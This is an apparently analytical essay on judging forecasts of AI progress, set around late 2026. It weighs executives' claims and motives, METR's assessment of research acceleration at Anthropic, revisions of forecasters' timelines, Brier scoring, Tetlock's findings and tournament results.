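The heads of AI companies see new models months before the public does. According to 凤凰网, Altman said on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast of 6 December 2026 that OpenAI's latest internal models had convinced him that most human intuitions about the limits of AI are wrong. A year earlier, he would have said that no machine could prove an encryption protocol unbreakable, but he is now agnostic about all such questions.

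An insider is more likely than an outsider to notice a real breakthrough, which makes the insider's testimony more valuable. But access doesn't reduce false alarms if the insider would praise a disappointing model just as warmly. Listeners also can't examine the models that changed Altman's mind.

An outside examiner can partly solve this problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It reviewed internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranges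 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Readers still have to take METR's word for much of what it reports about Anthropic's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR's word is still better evidence than Anthropic's alone, because METR doesn't sell AI models.

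The episode also shows that AI companies do not always exaggerate. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

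Anthropic may simply have been careful, since it also judged in its private report that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a company that wants to impress investors may also want to reassure regulators, and these motives bias its statements in opposite directions, so a listener has to consider which one applies to each statement.

### Do calls for limits count against interest?

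Courts often give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, because people seldom make up things that could lose them money or freedom. Altman's podcast remarks seem to fit this description. He called for a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because he wants people to be able to "still understand and make good predictions" about what is coming (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He was not very confident that people would be safe if AI began to improve itself without limit. He described himself as a natural-born accelerationist, and *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the conclusion regretful.

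A strict limit would restrict what OpenAI could build and sell, so the remarks do go somewhat against its interests. The conflict looks smaller in light of the proposal that Altman and Greg Brockman had published six days earlier. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and reserves the limits for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The limits would also bind every leading laboratory, so OpenAI would not fall behind its rivals, and a company near the front of a race may well prefer that everyone slow down together.

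The limits could also loosen over time. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, and that the thresholds could rise as confidence in them grew. Altman told the podcast that he did not think the limit had to last forever, because people will get smarter. A company that warns that its next product may be too clever for humanity is also promoting that product.

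The remarks are therefore only partly against interest. Suppose a chief executive who expected models to outrun human understanding would call for shared limits 40% of the time, and one who did not would call for them 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which would raise a prior of 10% to 18%. The ratio would be much higher if OpenAI had stopped its most promising research without waiting for others.

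Paul Christiano's testimony is a better example of speaking against interest. He heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as speaking privately. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He urged AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their secrets from theft. A pause would hurt the company he helps govern, and his forecast includes a probability and a date. But he has spent much of his career on AI safety, and predictions of danger make that work seem more important.

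Altman wants limits because he expects people to understand less without them. So even if he was sincere, his remarks don't support the hope that new models will deepen human understanding. His view is much closer to what Kissinger and his co-authors feared, that people will come to rely on results nobody can understand.

### Motives, repetition and loose wording

In an August 2026 interview reported by 虎嗅网, Altman said that computing infrastructure was fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. A company that has to raise that much money to build AI benefits when investors expect a revolution, so its chief executive has a reason to predict one whether or not it is coming. In the likelihood ratio, this motive raises the probability of such a forecast when no revolution is coming.

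If a speaker predicts a revolution before every release, the prediction is equally likely whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. Altman's predictions are more informative because his wording varies. It was much firmer in December 2026 than in October 2025, and a listener can learn more from that change than from his praise of another model.

Vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong, so a speaker risks little by making them. As Sanders points out, the singularity has no agreed threshold and no date. Altman said on the podcast that AI would make society much richer while GDP, the usual measure of a country's output, might go down. He may be right, since GDP can leave out the benefits of things that become very cheap, but then his forecast is compatible with GDP either rising or falling. His prediction that colds will disappear is easier to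 check, though it also has no date.

Quotation can make a forecast sound stronger than it was. In the version Stanciuc gives, Altman's widely repeated line about the eve of the singularity began with "I think the SF crowd is right". Without those words, he sounds as if he is announcing something he has seen coming himself, rather than agreeing with a view already common around him in San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices. A listener who treats Altman and that crowd as separate sources may count the same opinion twice.

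A forecast can still be true when the forecaster has a motive to make it, just as some drugs work even though their makers profit from saying so. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI is producing hundreds of important mathematical results as side projects to "hype up future model releases". Mathematicians can still check those proofs without trusting whoever published them. Motive matters most for claims that listeners can't check, which include nearly everything people say about models that nobody outside the company has used.

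### The November changes of mind

A person who publicly defended one view and then adopts another seems more credible than someone who held the new view all along. Several forecasters did this in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI that rapidly improves itself, gave the most detailed account.

In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term roughly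 means AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

METR's report influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other source. They inferred from it that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They acknowledged this failure and said they had not found a firm explanation for it.

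When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either an unlikely event has occurred or the model was wrong. One of the project's methods keeps only the old model's runs that match the observed speed-up, and the middle run has the superhuman researcher arriving in February 2027. That date deserves little weight because those runs come from the extreme edge of a model that had just failed. Simpler methods, which extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Because METR's measurement is rough, anyone who still partly trusts the August model should also suspect that the true speed-up is somewhat lower than 1.7.

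Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict the direction of their own next revision. Anyone who expects to shorten a forecast next month should shorten it today. The project's three updates in 2026 all moved towards earlier dates, which may mean it had been reacting too slowly. The pattern could also be chance, since three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought many people were changing their minds months later than they should have. He also worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

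Three days after the project's update, Patel announced his own reversal. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls spending a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His new forecast counts for more than an enthusiast's would because he had not predicted a revolution before every release, though a dramatic conversion can also attract an audience.

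But Patel and the AI Futures Project are not independent sources. Patel also begins with METR's report, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who works at the AI Futures Project, for helping research and write the essay. His next two pieces of evidence come from AI companies. OpenAI reported that its heaviest internal users of AI went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI its researchers used, which may be quite different from how much they discovered.

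Counting such witnesses separately can cause a large error. A witness with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises a prior of 10% to 40%, and a second, independent witness with the same ratio raises it to 80%. If the second only repeats the first, the probability stays at 40%. Patel also contributed something new by following AI's progress in mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Anyone can check that record, and the argument that AI research will follow the same path does not depend on Patel's reputation.

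### A longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had the same public evidence and remained less convinced. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's middle estimate for the automation of all work was 2040.

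Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself when its supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects AI to find more efficient ways to use those resources, which produces better AI that finds further improvements, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence is too weak to call it likely.

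Their numbers are closer than they look, because a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move someone from Erdil's position to even odds. Patel remarks that both men considered the difference fairly small and thought the world needed a plan. Their disagreement also shows how little one can infer from a forecaster's employer. Google DeepMind builds AI models and would presumably benefit from excitement about them, yet its researcher gave the longer timeline.

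Erdil also made predictions that people can check soon. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If neither happens, he will have been too optimistic about the near future, despite being the more cautious of the two.

### What these forecasts leave out

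A robot that folds laundry would not change how anyone explains the world, and a superhuman AI researcher would not do so directly. Lifland and colleagues define such a researcher by whether a company that had it would still want human researchers. If the company dismissed its human researchers, fewer people might understand how its models worked.

Patel argues that mathematicians want to extend human understanding, so inventing a field such as topology matters far more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone knows why. He expects AI to transform AI research sooner than mathematics, partly because AI research can do without new theory. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that models can ask powerful questions or open profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI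 solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. That is a good argument for rapid progress in AI, but it gives no reason to expect people's understanding to keep up.

*Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) reports a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which invited more than 2,000 technology experts to predict how AI would change human abilities and behaviour by 2035. Between late December 2024 and the start of February 2025, 301 of them answered at least one question. Of these, 61% expected the change to be at least "deep and meaningful", including 23% who expected it to be fundamental and revolutionary.

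The experts were more pessimistic about the ability closest to understanding. Half expected mostly negative change in people's capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex concepts, while 21% expected mostly positive change. The psychologist Russell Poldrack explained that most people dislike mental effort and that AI will make it easy to avoid. But more experts were hopeful than not about people's curiosity and capacity to learn. Both forecasts could be right if people in 2035 learn about more things but think less about each.

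The Elon researchers did not choose the experts at random, and most of those invited did not reply. Experts with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer. Suppose for simplicity that the centre invited exactly 2,000 people and that all 301 respondents answered the question about the size of the change. About 184 of them (61%) expected deep or dramatic change. If none of the other 1,699 agreed, the true share among those invited would be about 9%, and if all of them did, it would be about 94%. Both extremes are far-fetched, but the 61% figure does not rule them out. Even if everyone had replied, the result would describe only the experts on the centre's list.

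Anderson and Rainie call their canvass nonscientific, and its main value is the written reasons that nearly 200 of the experts gave. Poldrack, for example, argues that AI might weaken the habit of thinking hard, and a reader who had never considered this can judge his argument on its merits, however many experts agree with him. The canvass also asked about a whole decade, so an expert could predict revolutionary change without expecting any of it to be sudden. The opinions are also old by the standards of the field. While preparing the report, the centre's staff briefly tried language models and found nothing that the models could do as well as the staff could.

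### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about society, unlike one about the weather, can change what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. A false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Forecasts about AI can be self-fulfilling, partly because they attract investment. If investors believe that the next generation of models will transform science, they pay for more computing power, and better models arrive sooner. But investment can't guarantee a discovery, since no amount of it will produce a proof of a false conjecture.

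According to Pollak and colleagues, headlines alone can bring on philosophical vertigo. A forecast that AI will soon upset everyone's view of the world might therefore have that effect on some people even without a new model, and a survey taken afterwards would seem to confirm the forecast. To separate the effect of the forecast from that of the model, researchers would need to question people before the forecast, after it, and again after the model's release.

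Warnings tend not to come true if people act on them. OpenAI and seven other companies recently urged everyone to adopt new forms of encryption faster, and Altman told the podcast that AI models would probably find serious flaws in existing ones, according to 凤凰网. If banks and governments replace their encryption in time, the flaws will do little damage, and the warning may later look exaggerated.

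Lifland and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they forecast what will happen without a deliberate slowdown and then urgently call for one. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if companies carry on, and a 10% chance if they slow down. If a slowdown is 10% likely, the overall chance is 55%. If the forecast frightens enough people to make a slowdown 40% likely, the overall chance falls to 40%, though the forecasters have no reason to change the 60% or the 10%. If companies do slow down and no such system arrives in 2027, nobody can tell from that alone whether the 60% was right.

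## How past forecasts have turned out

In a 1909 essay, the American historian Henry Adams calculated when human thought would reach its limit. The essay appeared after his death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams treated the history of thought as a series of phases, like ice, water and steam. A religious phase had lasted many thousands of years, and a mechanical phase followed in about 1600, the time of Galileo and Bacon. He suspected that the dynamo and the theory of electromagnetism had already begun an electric phase.

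To date the later phases, Adams borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity. He supposed that each phase would last the square root of the number of years in the previous one. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last √300 years, or about 17, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of pure mathematics and metaphysics would then last about four years, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. Adams also tried ending the mechanical phase in 2000 instead. The electric phase would then last √400 years, or 20, the ethereal phase would last about four and a half, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

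That date depends on Adams's decision to count in years, though it may look uncanny to anyone who thinks AI is now transforming thought. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so in months the electric phase lasts five years instead of 17. The table shows the calculation in four units, starting each time from a mechanical phase that ended in 1900.

| Unit | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Thought reaches its limit |
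|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

A sound rule gives the same answer in any unit of time. Adams could have met this test by making the length of each phase a fixed fraction of the one before, but he would have had to estimate that fraction from past phases, and he could not say with confidence when even the mechanical phase had ended.

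Adams's forecast was also almost impossible to refute, because he said thought might either settle into a long stationary period after reaching its limit or give people control of cosmic forces. He was better at noticing that concepts had changed than at predicting when they would change again. He wrote that an average man in 1850 could follow Darwin but not the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose terms could not be translated into the older ones. Kuhn made a similar point about scientific revolutions half a century later.

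### How to score a forecast

If Adams had set resolution criteria, he would have had to say what an observer should see in 1921. Such criteria can be very simple. When Cowen asked in October 2025 whether scientific laboratories might get GPT-6 that year, Altman answered, "Not this year," according to Conversations with Tyler. Anyone could check that forecast on New Year's Day, and it was right. It is weak evidence of Altman's foresight, though, because he runs the company that chose the release date.

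In the same conversation, Cowen predicted that in about two and a half years, two or three people with AI would be running billion-dollar companies. That forecast can soon be scored. The only details to settle are whether contractors count as staff and whether the billion refers to sales or valuation.

A forecaster also needs a base rate, which is how often something similar has happened before. OpenAI had taken four whole-number steps before GPT-6, from GPT-1 to GPT-5. If only the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 turned a glimmer of an ability into the full ability, the base rate is one in four. Someone impressed by how much better GPT-3 wrote than GPT-2 might count that step too, which would make the rate two in four. Four cases are a very small sample, but they include the steps that Altman's analogy left out.

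The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The table shows how Altman would score on two readings of "a chance", his phrase for how likely GPT-6 was to succeed at science.

| Meaning of "a chance" | Score if GPT-6 succeeds | Score if GPT-6 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

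Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Altman gave no number, so a sympathetic listener can read "a chance" as 60% if GPT-6 succeeds and as 20% if it fails. Altman then scores 0.16 or 0.04 and looks like a good forecaster either way.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.24. If they instead claim to be certain that it will happen, they score 0 when it does and 1 when it doesn't, for a worse average of 0.40.

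Researchers average scores over many questions because one score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) separates two things the score rewards, calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They have good resolution (unrelated to resolution criteria) if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

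*AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives typical scores on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, scored 0.111, and the general public's median forecast scored 0.145. Scores can be compared only if they are for the same questions. If ten of a hundred events happen, someone who gave each event a 10% chance scores 0.09 without being able to tell those ten from the rest.

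### Can GPT-6 "really do it"?

Altman's comparison with GPT-4 sets a high standard, because ordinary users could see that model's leap by talking to it about almost any subject. A few impressive examples chosen by OpenAI would not meet that standard or the criteria below. The right-hand column gives the record up to early December 2026, three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

| Criterion | Record so far |
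|---|---|
| A GPT-6 model that the public can use answers a question specialists were already asking | Met in mathematics |
| People outside OpenAI can confirm the answer | Met for mathematical proofs; in biology, a partner company took part in the tests |
| The model supplies the main idea | Unclear in mathematics; partly met in biology |
| All of this happens in at least two sciences, one of them experimental, within a year of release | Not yet met; the year ends on 3 September 2027 |

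OpenAI announced at the launch that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The score does not show that the model added to human understanding, because somebody already knew the answers to the test questions. Fried reports that the model also helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. That is new knowledge, although it is unclear from "helped" who had the main idea. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results in October are further evidence that AI is adding to human understanding, but any that came from an unreleased model are evidence about a later generation.

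The best evidence from an experimental science came on 24 November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Protein design usually requires specialised biology models. The first experiment was about binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target and might, for example, block a molecule involved in a disease.

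凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional shapes to fit five target proteins. Specialised models then worked out which chains of amino acids should fold into those shapes and picked the candidates to test. Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19%. The two rates are only roughly comparable unless both groups used the same targets and binding test.

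In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are very small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 altered fragments from five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still bound their targets. These rates look far better than 10.9%, but the models started from molecules that already worked. Here too, it would help to know how often randomly altered fragments still bind. A rate of 66% would be a modest achievement if half of them did, but a remarkable one if almost none did.

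OpenAI's latest internal model did better than RFdiffusion on a computer-scored test of protein design, by 43.7% to 27.8%. The released GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on the three-dimensional part of the test. Only the released model's result is relevant to Altman's forecast. No laboratory had yet tested any of these designs.

The forecast has therefore come true if it required only new mathematics, but it is still unresolved for science in general. Criteria written in December 2026 are also less trustworthy than criteria written in October 2025 would have been, because whoever writes them already knows the results. That person could drop the requirement for an experimental science to make Altman's forecast succeed, or require a cure for a disease to make it fail.

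One detail of the protein work comes closer to understanding. To design a binder for a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote code to explore shapes that would support them. A biologist can read and dispute such a proposal. The success rate alone measures what the model can do, but the proposal would add to understanding if it helped someone explain why 35 designs worked and 287 did not.

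The change between generations has also been less sudden than Altman predicted, because some of the progress he expected from GPT-6 came before it. Two months after he called GPT-5's contributions "very tiny things", Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that the model had contributed to laboratory science in a way no earlier model had shown. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, had cut the cost of producing proteins by 40%.

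### A disappointment and a success

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that using it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many people expected a leap as large as GPT-4's in 2023, and many were disappointed within a day. Users complained that GPT-5 made simple mistakes and that OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o, an older model whose warmer manner they liked. Altman said that the system for choosing between quick answers and longer reasoning had broken down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

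A forecast giving an 80% chance that most users would find GPT-5 as big a leap as GPT-4 would have failed, with a Brier score of 0.64. But a forecast that GPT-5 would do useful laboratory work within a year would have looked hopeless in August and turned out right by February. Users' reactions in the first week reflected a faulty launch and the loss of a familiar product as well as the quality of the model. OpenAI had also released separate reasoning models, o1 and o3, between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so regular users had already seen part of the improvement.

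A forecast by the mathematician Terence Tao has proved much more accurate. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023), he expected AI of about 2026 to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research", and in many other fields, if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as internet search and programs that check proofs.

Tao made this forecast when GPT-4 was three months old. He said its mathematics often looked expert but proved to be nonsense on a close reading, though a specialist could sometimes repair the ideas into a correct argument. In September 2024 he compared a newer OpenAI model to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026 he was using AI regularly in his own research, including for a paper on the prime factors of consecutive integers, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest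 in telling this story, but the machine-checked proofs of the following autumn independently support his forecast.

His condition about proof checkers mattered a great deal, because these programs let mathematicians rely on a model that often makes mistakes. The forecast is harder to grade for the "many other fields", most of which have no such program.

Tao named a year and a role, and he based his forecast on trying the model on his own work. He gave no probability, and the condition "when used properly" would have let him blame any failure on careless users. If "I expect" meant 70%, his Brier score for mathematics is 0.09. But people remember his forecast partly because it came true, and other mathematicians may have made equally careful forecasts in 2023 that nobody now quotes. To learn how good forecasters usually are, researchers have to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known.

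### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting experts' forecasts and checking them against what happened. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and asked them, for example, whether a country's economy would grow faster, slower or at about the same rate. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 28,000 of these forecasts. On average the experts did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Outcomes they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

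Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big idea. The experts whom journalists quoted most often tended to be less accurate than obscure ones, probably because a confident person with a single theory makes a better interview.

Tetlock also recorded how the experts defended their failed forecasts. Some argued that a condition they had assumed was never met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Many said that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen, just later than they had predicted. Others said politics was too unpredictable for a fair test, blamed bad luck, or claimed to have made the right mistake because exaggerating a danger was safer than overlooking it. These defences let experts keep their theories. Those who had been wrong changed their minds less than they should have, judging by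 what they had told Tetlock before the outcome.

Forecasters of sudden change through AI can use every one of these defences. They can always say that a forecast with no date, such as Altman's about space elevators, was merely early. Some defences are sound, though. Lifland and colleagues said in advance that their dates assumed no deliberate slowdown, so they may fairly point to a slowdown if one happens. Someone who first mentions a condition after the forecast has failed deserves much less credit.

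Tetlock's experts mostly forecast political and economic events. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers that the psychologist Igor Grossmann helped to lead, tested forecasts of changes in what people feel and believe, which are closer to changes in understanding. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) describes the group's two tournaments. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias, and submitted 359 sets of monthly forecasts for the following year. Six months later, 120 teams received newer data and submitted 546 sets in the second tournament.

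The researchers compared these forecasts with three simple methods. Suppose a survey measure stands at 50, 52, 51 and 53 in four successive months. For the fifth month, the historical average gives a forecast of 51.5. A random walk, in which the measure changes only by chance, gives 53, and a straight line fitted to the four points gives 53.5. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than such methods, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, included people from several disciplines, relied on past data and kept their models simple.

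This result is a reason for caution about predictions that a new AI model will quickly change what the public believes. The forecasts covered the first year of the covid pandemic, when a social scientist might have expected knowledge of human behaviour to help, but the simple methods still did comparably well. They do well because sharp breaks are rare. If the measure in the example jumped to 70 in the fifth month, all three methods would miss it badly. They are a sensible starting point for a forecast, but they can't predict when a break will come.

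### Too little and too much

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has run the most useful tests of forecasts about AI itself. In its 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve.

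| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If all four are treated as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the specialists' is about 0.58, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who underestimated language models in general would get all four wrong, so the errors are not independent. Still, they were large, and they were largest among the superforecasters, who had excellent records in other fields.

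The superforecasters and specialists were too optimistic about some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the specialists 600,000, 60 times the actual amount. Developers can improve a language model with more computing power and better training, while a carbon-capture industry has to build plants and find someone to pay for them. The changes that forecasters expect AI to bring to institutions may face obstacles more like those of carbon capture.

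Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individually, they were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

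People's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of the danger from AI or other threats by 2100. A good record over three years is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's view of the rest of the century.

The institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026.

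The experts' score on that question is a respectable 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect how surprising the date was. If the chance were the same in each of the fifteen years, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year, and a question about that year alone would have given them a score of about 0.88.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that produced another underestimate. The panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's work, that AI completes at least 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of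 the increase that experts had expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

Respondents to the same survey rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is that of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the panellists changed their answer by no more than a point, so nine months of rapid progress had not suddenly changed how most of them saw AI.

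Experts still gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. In this survey, AGI exists when more than half of the panel agree that it does, under a demanding definition that covers every occupation that is not mainly physical. Voting is a practical way to settle a question that has no agreed measurement, but it means the panellists are partly forecasting their own opinions. They answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and the next round of forecasts may be quite different.

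*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys of AI researchers. The median date for AGI was 2061 in the survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the one from 2023. The change may reflect real progress, but forecasters have long tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future, and in 2023 the year 2047 was 24 years away. If that habit explained the date, the median in a survey taken ten years later would be near 2057.

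AI models have also become good forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the best models are now probably as accurate as the median superforecaster forecast, though the differences are too small to show that any model is better. *AIA Forecaster* points out that ForecastBench is a fairly easy test. Skill on its questions may not carry over to rare upheavals, just as forecasting skill did not for the people in the 2022 tournament.

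None of these tournaments has yet scored a forecast about whether people understand more. The panel came closest in spring 2026, when it asked how AI would affect people's abilities in the United States over the next 20 years. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. 58% of experts and 37% of the public expected people to get better at making difficult decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute cannot grade these answers until someone decides whether to test people with or without their AI models.

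## Measuring jumps between model generations

Extending the current trend is usually a good way to forecast, but it fails at a discontinuity. The size of the error can then measure the jump.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the error in years of progress at the old rate:

years ahead = (gain ÷ old yearly rate) − years since the last result

The subtraction matters because a measure that stays flat for a century and then catches up in one step has only returned to its trend.

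### Ten large jumps in history

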